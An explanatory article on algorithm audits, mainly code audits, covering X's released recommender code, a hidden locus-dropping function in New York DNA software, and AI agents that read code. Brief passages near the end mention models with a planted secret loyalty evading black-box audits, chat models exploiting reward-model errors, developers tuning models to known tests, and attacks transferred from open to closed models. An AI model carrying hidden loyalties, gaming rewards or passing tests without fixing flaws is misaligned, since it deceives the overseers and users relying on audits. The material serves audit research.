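# Code, functional and impact audits of algorithmic systems

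## What an algorithm audit is, and its three kinds

An algorithm audit is a structured, independent examination of an algorithmic system, or of the organisation that runs it, against a stated baseline such as a law, a technical standard, a company policy or an ethical principle. Auditors can read the system's code (a code audit), test what the system does and why (a functional audit, often called a "functionality audit"), or measure how its outputs affect people (an impact audit). Regulators, companies, journalists and academics audit software that ranks job applicants, sets prices, recommends videos or estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend.

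### Algorithmic systems

An algorithmic system is software that makes or informs decisions, together with its data, its settings and the people and organisation that use it. The software can be very simple. *Auditing algorithms*, a 2022 discussion paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators, covers everything from simple statistical models to machine learning. It also stresses the wider "decision architecture" in which the software sits. For example, a supermarket's facial recognition system may classify a customer as old enough to buy alcohol, but a member of staff may still review the result before the sale, and an auditor who studied only the software would miss that review.

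Programmers write some decision rules by hand. A hiring tool might add two points for each year of relevant experience and reject anyone with fewer than ten points, and a person who reads the program can find and question both numbers. Other rules come from data. The tool's supplier collects several years of old applications, each marked with whether the employer hired the person, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the model's many numerical weights until its scores roughly reproduce the old decisions, without anyone writing down the resulting rule. Mittelstadt (2016), in *Auditing for Transparency in Content Personalization Systems*, describes a neural network that learns to name dog breeds. People supply labelled pictures and expert knowledge about traits such as skull shape, but the network builds its own classes from the pictures and may rely on different features from those a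 person would look for.

### What makes an examination an audit

Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, observed that people now call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, defines an audit more strictly, as a structured process in which an auditor compares the past or present behaviour of a person, an organisation or a technical system with predefined standards, regulations or norms. The auditor must be operationally independent of whoever is being examined.

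Audits vary in structure, but *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) describes a common order of work. Auditors first decide which system to examine and what harm to look for. They then specify the standard the system should meet, measure the system against it, and take the results to people who can act on them, such as managers, regulators or the public.

Birhane and colleagues accept auditors who work for the same company as the engineers, provided that the auditors or the audit process is sufficiently separate from the system's development. The baseline can be as vague as a list of ethical principles or as exact as a number, but an audit must have one. Without it, an auditor can describe a system but has no grounds for passing or failing it. The DRCF similarly holds that auditors who share no agreed standards can give advice but not assurance.

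There is less agreement on whether an audit must also have consequences. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) requires only a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation. Birhane and colleagues also require that an audit aim at accountability, which excludes academic papers that study fairness in the abstract. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), which examines audits of software for analysing DNA evidence, adopts that definition and extends it, so that an audit continues after the performance analysis until the organisation answers for what the auditor found. It also warns of "audit washing", where a weak audit lends credibility to a bad system. Because of that risk, it is worth asking of any published audit what baseline the auditor used and who had to respond.

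### One hiring tool, three audits

Suppose an employer uses a tool to score job applications and draw up a shortlist. The tool shortlists 300 of every 1,000 male applicants and 225 of every 1,000 female applicants. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a well-known baseline for hiring tools, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The tool would meet this baseline if it shortlisted 15 more of every 1,000 women.

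The numbers are invented, but a real law covers this situation. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use such tools to commission an independent bias audit and publish the results, as the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, explains in its study of the law.

A code auditor would examine the program and its settings to check whether it reads the applicant's sex, or something that can stand in for it, such as a gap in employment. The auditor would also check who set the cut-off score, and where. If the supplier trained a model, the auditor would also examine its weights and the old hiring decisions used to train it.

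A functional auditor would run the tool. In one test, the auditor would submit pairs of applications that differ only in the first name and compare the scores. In another, the auditor would check whether high scores go to people who can do the job, since the tool's stated purpose is to find such people. The auditor would also try to explain individual scores by identifying what in an application lowered its score.

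An impact auditor would start with what happened to real applicants. The 30% and 22.5% figures are the kind of result an impact audit produces. The auditor would then ask whether the gap appears in every type of job or only some, how many people it affects, and how much missing an interview harms them.

These auditors can reach different answers without making a mistake. The code might not refer to sex, and the paired applications might score alike, but the ratio could still be 0.75 because the tool marks down career breaks and more of the women have taken one.

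### Where the three kinds come from

Reading programs as part of an audit began with accountants. When companies moved their books onto computers in the 1950s, their auditors kept working by hand, "around the computer" (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*). In the 1970s the Equity Funding scandal and the American Foreign Corrupt Practices Act pushed companies to build controls into their accounting systems, and auditors then had to examine the systems themselves. Computer auditors had founded an association in 1969, but only 15% of corporations in a 1977 poll had a computer-audit function, according to ISACA's short history of the profession, *Computer Technology and Auditing*. *Auditability of Software* (Weiss, 1980) ranked techniques for auditing software by cost, timing and effectiveness, and *Program Review* (Earl, 1980) reported that program review was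 "becoming an accepted technique in computer auditing". Program review was a forerunner of the code audit, although its users cared about reliable accounts and had no particular interest in fairness.

Social scientists have also used "audit" to mean a test for discrimination. In the United States of the 1940s and 1950s, civic groups and researchers worked together to document racial discrimination before any civil rights statute forbade it. In the 1970s, Vecchione and colleagues write, the Department of Housing and Urban Development paid for large tests in which people went looking for homes in person, and the tests showed discrimination against Black tenants and buyers across the country. Later researchers often sent written applications instead of testers. In the best-known study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with four made-up résumés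 each. According to Mökander, the résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with Black-sounding names. The researchers needed no access to the employers' reasoning because they could vary the names and compare the responses.

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) applied this method to internet platforms. It opens with SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines owned and rigged to show its own flights first. In 1984 US regulators ordered the operators of such systems to disclose, on request, the criteria they used to sort flights and the weight of each. Sandvig and colleagues classify such disclosure as one audit design, the code audit, and describe four others: collecting information from ordinary users, sending automated queries ("scraping"), running fake accounts ("sock puppets"), and recruiting people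 to act as testers. They expected little from the code audit and thought recruiting testers was the most promising design.

Mittelstadt's 2016 article examines how personalising news, search results and advertisements affects political debate. It defines auditing as the investigation of "the functionality and impact of decision-making algorithms", and so distinguishes two kinds. Functionality auditing lets the auditor predict how the system will treat a new input and explain why it made a decision. Impact auditing "investigates the types, severity, and prevalence of effects of an algorithm's outputs". The article mentions code audits only briefly, as "also feasible in some cases", and warns that big programs written by large teams take too much effort to untangle and that some bias emerges only when the program processes particular data.

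Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, later listed the three kinds in one sentence. Functionality audits examine the rationale behind a decision, code audits examine the source code, and impact audits examine the effects of the outputs. The list left out Mittelstadt's point about predicting new results and the warning about code. Mökander repeated the list in 2023, restored the "types, severity and prevalence" of effects, and added that the approaches complement one another.

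The three kinds of audit overlap. Mittelstadt counts a proof that a program correctly implements its algorithm as part of checking functionality, though such a proof requires the code. Mittelstadt also says that impact auditing can verify functionality, and classifies sock puppets and scraping as impact auditing, though another author might well call them functional tests. The three names are therefore more useful for describing what an auditor is examining than for classifying every published audit.

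### Who audits, and when

Raji and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google at the time, call an audit internal if employees carry it out while the product is still in development, with access to its makers and documents. Outsiders carry out external audits, typically after launch and with access to little more than the product's outputs. Birhane and colleagues instead call an auditor internal if it has a contract with the organisation under audit, and external if it does not. The difference matters for cases like the hiring tool. If the employer pays a consultancy to carry out the legally required audit, most people would call the consultancy external, but Birhane and colleagues would call it internal. They have a point, since the employer usually chooses and pays the auditor. However, auditors without a contract struggle to get information and risk retaliation from the company.

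Audits also differ in timing. An ex ante audit takes place before anyone puts the system into use, and an ex post audit takes place afterwards. Birhane and colleagues add a middle case, *in media res*, for systems that developers release to a limited group, revise and release again. Timing does not follow neatly from the kind of audit. A functional auditor can send paired applications through the hiring tool a month before launch or five years after it, and the code is there to read at either point. An impact audit, which counts effects on real applicants, usually has to wait for some. (Impact assessment, a related procedure with a different history, usually begins before deployment.)

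Independent audits tend to come late in a system's life. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) lists the bias audit, which researchers and journalists carry out after deployment, as a narrow test of inputs against outputs derived from the discrimination experiments. It contrasts this with regulatory inspection, a broad compliance check closer to a financial audit, for which an inspector needs legal powers or the company's cooperation.

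### Levels of access

What an auditor can find out depends heavily on what the auditor can see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access into levels. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also see the system's internals, which in a neural network are the weights and the intermediate values it computes from them. Grey-box access gives a partial view of the internals. Outside-the-box access covers everything around the system, including documents, training data, the developer's own test results and details of deployment.

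Authors disagree about where source code belongs. Casper and colleagues count it as outside-the-box, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts it as white-box. For audits of hand-written rules the white-box label makes more sense, because there the code is the inner working and the program has no weights to inspect. Matched to the three kinds of audit, the levels look roughly like this:

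| Kind of audit | Least access that will do | What further access adds |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | White-box: source code and settings, plus weights if the system learned its rules | Outside-the-box: training data, design documents, evidence of which version is running |
| Functional audit | Black-box, plus a statement of what the system is for | White-box: a better explanation of why an output came out as it did |
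| Impact audit | Outputs for real people and the groups they belong to, from the operator's records (outside-the-box) or from the people themselves | Outside-the-box: how staff used the outputs and what happened to people afterwards |

An impact auditor can sometimes work without the operator's involvement. Mittelstadt's example is personalised pricing on Amazon, which shoppers could detect by sharing time-stamped prices for the same product. The comparison would show that prices differed, but not why.

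*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors should get at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit. Casper and colleagues argue, in effect, that this minimum is too low. No auditor can try every possible input, so queries can prove that a fault exists but can hardly prove that there are none. The two positions are compatible, and both seem right for the hiring tool. A few thousand paired applications would be well worth having, but they would not show how the tool treats a career break if none of them included one.

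Outsiders rarely inspect source code. *WEIRD Audits?* (2024) reviews 176 audits of online platforms, and *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that only one of them inspected source code directly. This count is weak evidence about what happens inside companies, because the review excluded 50 studies for covering systems that did not face the public, and engineers who check their own employer's code rarely publish what they find.

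## Code audits: reading the program

A code auditor reads a program and its settings to find the rule behind a decision. *WEIRD Audits?* reviewed 176 studies and found only one code audit, which examined mobile news apps. It attributes this scarcity to large technology companies keeping most of their algorithms secret. Matthew Weber and Allie Kosterich could read the code of 59 news apps because the apps' makers had published it.

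Unlike most large platforms, X (formerly Twitter) has published much of the code behind its recommendations, first in March 2023 and then in a major update in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the updated release and wrote down a procedure that an auditor could follow elsewhere.

### The steps of a code audit

The procedure was meant for recommender systems, but it suits the hiring tool too. Suppose the tool's supplier has handed the program to an auditor.

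1. Fix the version. Programmers change software all the time, so the auditor picks one dated copy and ties every finding to it. Bekavac and Mayer worked from a single "commit", a saved state of the code with its own identifier, which a public archive also holds.
2. Choose a question. "Is this code fair?" gives a reader nowhere to begin. "What can take points off an applicant with a career break?" does. The supplier's own claims about the tool help the auditor decide where to look, but they prove nothing about the code.
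3. Enter where decisions reach users. In the hiring tool, this is the code that writes out the shortlist.
4. Trace each decision back to whatever produces it. The shortlist depends on a score and a cut-off. The score is a sum of several items, and one of them is the number of months since the applicant's last job, which the program gets from another service that reads CVs. The auditor follows each value until its origin turns up or the trail leaves the code.
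5. Check that the program actually calls the code. Old software is full of abandoned functions. A rule that deducts points from applicants over fifty looks alarming, but if nothing calls it, no applicant to this version has lost points by it.
6. Record what is missing. If the cut-off sits in a database that the supplier kept back, the auditor notes the gap and the question it leaves open.

Bekavac and Mayer call this a backwards walk. It lets the auditor skip a lot of irrelevant code, but it finds only what feeds the chosen decision. If the hiring tool also sold applicants' details to an advertiser, an auditor who started from the shortlist might miss the sale.

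### The audit of X

X's released code has about 615,000 lines, mostly in Scala and Java, spread over dozens of services. Bekavac and Mayer started from the "For You" timeline, the feed that users see, and illustrated the method by following one post through it. The post is a reply by an author who pays for X's blue checkmark and whom the viewer does not follow.

The program first collects candidate posts, drawing on about 35 sources for accounts that the viewer does not follow. It discards anything older than 48 hours, along with duplicates and posts the viewer has already seen. Other services then attach information about the post, including the author's paid status. A ranking model named Navi estimates the probability of 15 kinds of engagement, such as a like or a reply, and the program combines the estimates into a score:

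score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Each p is a probability, and each w is a weight for how much X values that kind of engagement. The program then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 0.5625 of the original score.

A reader of the code therefore learns the form of the calculation but not the real weights. Every weight in the release defaults to zero, and X sets the real values elsewhere. X may also override the two factors of 0.75, and the release does not include Navi.

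Bekavac and Mayer sort components into four tiers, according to how much of each an outsider can inspect:

| Tier | What the auditor can see | Example from X |
|---|---|---|
| Class I, fully inspectable | The logic and its numbers | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| Class II, parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X runs it with | The factor that lowers the score of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow |
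| Class III, interface only | That the program asks for something, and what kind of answer it gets | The component that attaches labels from Grok, X's language model, to each post |
| Class IV, opaque | A name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts, which X can offer to users through extra channels |

They found 13 dead ends, places where code that the timeline depends on needs something that X did not release. Only three are in Class II, while six are in Class III and four in Class IV.

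| Missing from the release | Class | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| Navi, the default ranking model | III | How does X score posts, and how much do paid status and Grok's labels count? |
| Phoenix, an alternative ranking model | III | Does X rank posts with it, and how? |
| Real values of the 30 ranking weights | II | Which kinds of engagement does X reward? |
| On/off settings for Grok, Phoenix and other parts | II | Which parts run at all? |
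| Settings and data for the reputation score | II | How does reputation affect ranking? |
| Services that supply interest-similarity scores | III | How do a viewer's interests affect ranking? |
| Grok's prompts and model | III | How does Grok arrive at a label? |
| Definitions of Grok's labels | IV | What labels exist, including political ones? |
| Identifiers of Grok's topic categories | III | Which topic does each score refer to? |
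| Whatever fills the evergreen table | IV | What makes a post evergreen? |
| Whatever fills the evergreen video index | III | Which videos can X retrieve regardless of age? |
| Source of the Gold, Gray and Legacy badges | IV | How does X assign them? |
| The product behind the video carousel | IV | Which rules select and rank its videos? |

The fifth step, checking what the program calls, kept this list from growing much longer. The 2025 update left three older pipelines in the repository that refer to 36 parameters the release no longer defines. The current timeline never reaches these references, and the July 2023 version still defines all 36 parameters, so they are not the dead ends they appear to be.

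The same check changes what an auditor can fairly say about paid reach. In March 2023 the code multiplied a paying author's score by 4 for viewers who followed the author and by 2for those who did not. The 2025 release has dropped these boosts or left them in code that nothing calls, so the 2023 numbers are not evidence that X still applies them. The ranking model now takes paid status as one of its inputs, but outsiders cannot measure its effect from the code. A 2023 service that puts paying authors first by default also remains in the release, and the push notification code still calls it.

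The 2025 update added 65,319 lines in one commit, and it matters largely because of its use of Grok. When X switches the Grok layer on, the program attaches 13 Grok features to each post, for traits such as spam, violence, low quality and "slop". Four filters can then remove posts that Grok has labeled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. An auditor can read the filters in full, but the release doesn't define "spam" or "slop", because Grok assigns those labels and the code receives only the results. In the older system, auditors could at least see how the classifiers were designed, even where X withheld their weights.

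Publishing Grok's prompts and weights would only partly solve this. It would move the component up from Class III to Class II in Bekavac and Mayer's classification, but a language model can label the same post differently on different runs. X generates the labels once and stores them, so an auditor would also need the stored labels.

One Grok label marks a post's political inclination as left, right or neutral. A comment in the code says that X uses the label only for metrics, and the trace supports this for the released code, where no filter or ranking input uses it. The program can also log how many posts of each kind it showed a given viewer, but this logging is off by default in the release. Only a reader of the code could find such a label, because an experiment with fake accounts would not detect a label that changes nothing in the feed.

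These findings all concern the released code. Bekavac and Mayer could not tell which settings X uses, how often any mechanism operates or what it does to users' feeds, and they did not analyse a rewritten version that X published separately in January 2026. Their audit is most useful for showing researchers what to request. Those with a legal right to data, for example under the EU's Digital Services Act, can now ask for 30 named weights instead of "the algorithm".

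### What reading code can establish

Mittelstadt divides the verification of a system into three checks, which correspond to stages in building it. The definition check tests whether the algorithm is mathematically correct, the implementation check tests whether the code carries out the algorithm according to its specification, and the configuration check tests whether the system is set up properly for its task. Mittelstadt lists all three under functionality auditing, but adds that a functionality auditor should be able to take the first two for granted. Someone still has to carry out those two checks, and a code auditor is well placed to do so.

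The hiring rule gives two points for each year of relevant experience and rejects anyone with fewer than ten points. To check the definition, an auditor might prove that more experience never lowers a score. The implementation could still be wrong if a programmer wrote "ten or fewer", which would reject applicants with exactly five years' experience, who should pass. Even if the program were perfect, the configuration could be wrong, for instance if a manager had raised the cut-off to twelve without telling anyone. X's release lets outsiders examine much of the implementation but very little of the configuration.

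Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, describe what an analyst can learn by reading a program without running it. The reader can find out what data the program takes in, what sort of output it can produce, and where it branches, treating inputs above some threshold differently from those below. This supports a kind of negative finding that testing rarely can. If no part of the hiring program receives the applicant's sex, the program cannot use it directly, whatever the applications look like. (It can still use a stand-in such as a career break.)

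Reading the code can also expose special cases. Kroll and colleagues note that Volkswagen designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests. Regulators who ran only the standard test would have measured low emissions. A reader with the source code would have had access to the branch responsible, although recognising its purpose might have taken some work.

Reading and running a program also complement each other. If the code shows that the hiring tool deducts three points for every career break longer than a year, and does nothing else with the length of the break, one test of a two-year break covers every break longer than a year. Without the code, the auditor would have to test many lengths and hope that the tool treated the untested ones the same way.

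None of this shows that a rule is good. Code is exact, while laws and policies are often vague on purpose, so Kroll and colleagues expect people to keep arguing about whether a correctly working program complies with them.

### A hidden function in DNA software

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool to interpret samples that contain DNA from several people. The tool compares two explanations of the evidence E. In the prosecution's version, Hp, the suspect's DNA is in the sample, and in the defence's version, Hd, it is not. The result is a likelihood ratio:

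LR = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)

A ratio above 1 favours the prosecution and a ratio below 1 favours the defence. The tool calculates a ratio for each of 15 places on the genome (loci) and multiplies the ratios.

The laboratory used the tool in about 1,350 criminal cases from 2011 on, according to the investigative newsroom ProPublica, and for years it successfully opposed defence lawyers' requests to examine the source code. In 2016, in *U.S. v. Johnson*, Judge Valerie Caproni became the first judge to make the laboratory hand over the code. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reports that she found it relevant and admissible, at least at a pretrial hearing on expert testimony.

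Nathaniel Adams, an expert for the defence, then found a function named CheckFrequencyForRemoval. At each locus, it adds up the population frequencies of the observed DNA variants. If the total reaches 97% in any of four reference populations, the function removes that locus from the calculation. *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* notes that this contradicted the method the laboratory had described in testimony and in peer-reviewed papers. The laboratory had taken the tool offline soon after its launch in April 2011 and modified it, but never reported the new function to the state commission that had approved the tool.

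Deleting a locus can change which side the result favours. Suppose that 14 loci give a combined ratio of 8 and the remaining one gives 0.05. The full result is 0.4, which favours the defence. If the function drops the last locus, the tool reports 8, which favours the prosecution. Such loci can be important to an innocent suspect. When the variants observed at a locus account for 97% of those in the population, almost anyone will fit, so a failure to fit may be strong evidence of innocence.

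Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, measured the effect after Caproni had unsealed the code and ProPublica had published it. They ran the tool with the function on and off, using 439 mixtures from the laboratory's validation study. The function dropped data in 104 of them (23.7%). They then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them, a total of 28,000 comparisons. In five, the function changed a correct result to one that wrongly implicated the person. It also corrected about as many errors, but overall it skewed the ratios for non-contributors towards inclusion.

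These numbers are small, and Matthews and colleagues found no sign that the laboratory had meant to harm defendants. But the laboratory had sworn that the change did not affect the tool's methodology, which is hard to reconcile with a function that dropped data from almost a quarter of the laboratory's own samples.

In Mittelstadt's terms, this was a failure of implementation. The program did not follow the definition the laboratory had published. An outside tester would have had difficulty finding this, because there is no agreed true likelihood ratio to compare with the tool's answer, even for a mixture whose contributors are known. A comment in the code, however, plainly describes what the function does. Matthews and colleagues still had to run the code to learn how often the function mattered.

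### Bias that comes from the data

The usual objection to code audits, which Mittelstadt raised, is that some bias emerges only with particular data. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) gives the example of a British medical school that developed a program in the 1980s to sort its applications. The school based the program on admission files from earlier years, when its staff had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced that bias.

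The code for a procedure that learns from old decisions is the same whether those decisions were fair or not, so an auditor who had only that code could study it closely and find no fault. *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim, 2017) makes a broader argument in reply to Kroll and colleagues: even careful technical constraints cannot guarantee a fair outcome, because the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes rather than in the code.

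In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) describe a "code/data audit", in which the auditor gets the models, the training data and existing user data as well as the code. Their example is an audit of Pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates with AI. Researchers examined the fairness of the screening system from the inside. Critics later objected that Pymetrics had funded the researchers and that the audit covered only technical matters. Meßmer and Degeling write that an audit of the code alone cannot assess risks that arise from how people use a platform.

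The objection has less force against rules that people write by hand. If the hiring tool takes points off for career breaks, an auditor can see the deduction in the code, but not how many of the women applying have taken a break. A code audit can therefore identify a suspicious mechanism, but measuring its harm requires data on real applicants.

### Whether the disclosed code is the code that runs

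An operator could also show the auditor one program and run another, even without any dishonesty. Elon Musk, the owner of X, said in March 2023 that the company would update its algorithm "every 24 to 48 hours", but the repository that Bekavac and Mayer audited has had only two substantive updates since its first release. Kroll and colleagues note that the same line of code can behave very differently with another version of its supporting software, so even a faithful copy of the program may mislead the auditor.

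A code audit can miss a rigged lottery. Suppose a program gives each entrant a random number and the lowest numbers win. An auditor may read every line and find the program fair, but the operator can still run it repeatedly in private until a friend wins, then publish that run. Reading the code can't reveal this because the same program would produce an honest run.

An auditor with good access can partly check whether the disclosed code is the code in use by sampling past decisions from the operator's logs, running the same inputs through the disclosed code and comparing the results. This will catch an operator who disclosed the wrong version by mistake. It is weaker against a dishonest operator, who could rewrite the logs too.

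Kroll and colleagues would prefer operators to build the evidence into the system from the start. Before making any decisions, the operator would publish a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the content of the program without revealing it. If the operator later showed an auditor a different program, the string would not match. A zero-knowledge proof could also show that a particular decision followed from the committed rule while keeping the rule secret. For the lottery, the operator would also need a source of random numbers outside its control. These methods answer the objection convincingly, but an auditor cannot add them to a system whose designers left them out.

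### The theoretical limit

Computer science sets a limit on what any analysis of programs can do. Imagine a perfect checker for hiring software. Given any program, it answers correctly whether the program ever gives different scores to two applicants who differ only in sex. Now take any other program A and any input i, and write a hiring program T that does the following:

1. Run A on i and ignore the result.
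2. Score the applicant, and take off ten points if the applicant is a woman.

If A eventually stops, T goes on to the second step and discriminates. If A runs forever, T never produces a score, so it never gives two applicants different scores. The checker's result for T would therefore show whether A stops on input i. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine this correctly for every program and every input, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

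The argument applies to much more than discrimination. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Kroll and colleagues conclude that analysis of an existing program is always incomplete, and that observers can be sure of a property only if the designers built the system to guarantee it.

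Rice's theorem rules out a method that works on every program, but it does not rule out a proof about a particular program. For example, the ten-point hiring rule is short arithmetic, so an auditor could prove within minutes that it ignores sex. A checker can avoid the theorem's limit by answering "don't know" in hard cases or by always erring on the side of caution. Kroll and colleagues also describe software verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program has some property under all conditions, and report that the aviation industry uses it.

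In practice, auditors run into other obstacles long before this one. Bekavac and Mayer reached 13 dead ends in X's code, all because X had withheld something. The theorem is a good reason to distrust anyone who sells a universal bias detector, but it shouldn't stop auditors from reading the code.

### The labour of reading

Mittelstadt's other objection, in 2016, was that big programs take a lot of work to untangle. At ten seconds a line, one person working 40 hours a week would need about 43 weeks to read the 615,000 lines of X's release once, and the company would have changed the code by then. Meßmer and Degeling likewise list short development cycles among the main difficulties of code audits.

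Careful readers also miss flaws in code. Kroll and colleagues cite Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk. It came from a common programming error and went unnoticed for two years in open-source code that anyone could read. The best commercial tools for finding that class of error also missed it, because its structure differed slightly from what they searched for. Some programmers even compete to write code that looks innocent to other programmers but misbehaves.

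AI has since reduced the human effort needed to read code. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) defines an AI agent as a model that calls tools in a loop, for example to open a file or run a command, until it determines that its task is done. Such an agent does not have to read a whole program at once. *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026) had agents explore code repositories in this way to classify items in them, and found that the approach worked regardless of the items' size. Classifying is easier than auditing, but the backwards walk also consists largely of opening one file to find out which to open next.

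The cost is low compared with human labour. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, reports that the agent RepoAudit took an average of 0.44 hours and $2.54 to audit a project. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) measured the cost per warning as $1.77 and 2.4 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Code and $2.93 and 8.1 minutes for OpenAI's Codex, and concluded that such tools were too expensive and slow for large projects. They may be for a company that wants to scan all its software after every change, but they look affordable for an auditor. At those rates, a thousand warnings from Claude Code would cost $1,770 and take 40 hours, one week of the 43.

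The quality of the findings is harder to judge. *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026) compared two approaches on eleven web applications. When researchers asked a model to find bugs, it found 1,824 that they could reproduce. The other approach used an agent to prepare the code for symbolic execution, a technique that works out mathematically which inputs lead down each path of a program. It found only 221 bugs, but the model working alone had missed a third of them, mostly ones triggered by unusual inputs, which people also tend to overlook. False alarms are still a problem, and RepoAudit has a separate component that checks each report before accepting it.

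These studies all concern bugs, meaning crashes, security holes and wrong results. An auditor often wants to know instead whether a program does what its owner has said it does. The function in the New York DNA software did exactly what its programmer intended, but it was a fault because it departed from what the laboratory had told courts and scientists. *PROBE* (2026), whose title says that leading coding agents find different bugs from those that maintainers fix, used a short instruction in one experiment to look for "real bugs, vulnerabilities and correctness issues". An agent given only that instruction might well have passed over the function. It would have needed the laboratory's testimony and papers as well as the code, and an instruction to compare them. There is no obvious reason why a current agent could not do this, but bug-finding scores are only indirect evidence that it would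 do it well.

In their audit of X's code, Bekavac and Mayer used several versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus to locate definitions and trace references across files, then checked every claim about the code themselves against the fixed version of the code. This let two researchers audit a release that would once have needed a large team. Mittelstadt's objection about labour therefore no longer seems decisive, though even a large team could not have got past the 13 dead ends.

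## Code audits when the rules are learned from data

A hand-written hiring tool that deducts points for career breaks contains a line of code for that rule. If a tool learns the same rule from past hiring decisions, its code only multiplies and adds numbers, and the penalty is stored as a value in a separate file of weights.

### The same code, opposite decisions

Suppose the program uses two facts about each applicant: years of relevant experience (x₁) and the length of any career break in years (x₂). It computes

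score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and shortlists everyone who scores at least 6. Anna has eight years' experience and took a two-year break. Ben has four years' experience and took no break.

| Weights | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ = 1, w₂ = −0.5 | 8 − 1 = 7, shortlisted | 4 − 0 = 4, rejected |
| w₁ = 2, w₂ = −6 | 16 − 12 = 4, rejected | 8 − 0 = 8, shortlisted |

Both decisions flip, though not a character of the code has changed.

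Reading the training program would not help the auditor either. Suppose it finds the weights that reproduce the marks managers once gave these two people. If the managers gave Ben 8 and Anna 4, then 4w₁ = 8, so w₁ = 2, and 16 + 2w₂ = 4, so w₂ = −6. If they gave Ben 4 and Anna 7, the same program produces w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −0.5. The result depends on the managers' opinions of career breaks, which are in the records, not in the program.

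When a model has only two weights, the auditor can open the file and read them. Under the second set, a year's break lowers the score by six points, as much as three years' experience raises it. Nobody can read a large neural network this way. Llama 3.3 70B, the language model behind two of the experiments below, has about 70 billion weights, and no single weight has to correspond to anything a person would recognise. An auditor may also not get the file, as Bekavac and Mayer found with X's ranking model.

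### What the auditor examines instead

The natural place to start is the training data, where an auditor can trace a fault to its origin. For the hiring tool, an auditor would check how often managers turned down people with career breaks who were otherwise as well qualified as those they hired. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used datasets that found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse, that earlier checks had missed. Training data can also show whether a developer trained a model on the questions later used to test it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that black-box auditors detected almost nothing in models with a planted loyalty, while a review of the training data flagged planted examples.

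Training data can show an auditor what a model could have learned, but not what it did learn, because many different sets of weights may fit the same records. The data may also be poorly documented. According to *Can AI be Auditable?*, developers often regard documenting their data as slow and optional, so an auditor may be unable to find out who labelled the examples or what was removed.

The training objective is the quantity that training is meant to raise or lower. The hiring tool's objective is agreement with managers' past decisions. An auditor can object to that before examining the model's weights, because agreeing with managers is different from finding people who can do the job. An objective can also sound reasonable and still produce a bad model. Developers of chat systems often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will like, and then train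 the chat model to score highly with it. The chat model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which an auditor can't find by reading the objective.

Weights are most useful to an auditor who can change them, for example by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Casper and colleagues report that a small number of examples can bring back harmful abilities that a developer tried to remove, so an auditor can use fine-tuning to look for abilities that ordinary questions would not reveal. Fine-tuning shows what someone could make the model do, which may be very different from what it does for its current users.

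Activations are the intermediate values that a network computes for a particular input. A common way to study them is with a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept from the activations alone. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than many harmless conversations. An auditor could probe the hiring tool's activations for the applicant's sex in the same way. A successful probe would prove less, because a network can carry information that has no effect on its score. A probe might also miss information that is present because the probe itself is poor.

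### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit of systems that learn their rules from data. Nobody can try every input, and queries cannot separate a model from the filters around it, so an auditor may attribute a filter's caution to the model. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Explanations obtained without access to the model's internals are also unreliable. Methods that alter an input and observe the output often misidentify the cause, and when language models explain their own answers, the explanations tend not to match the process that produced the answers.

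White-box access gives the auditor better ways to search for failures. One is to use the gradient, which shows for every number in the input whether a slight increase would push the output towards a chosen failure or away from it. Without white-box access, an auditor has to guess, or estimate the gradient from many queries. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones.

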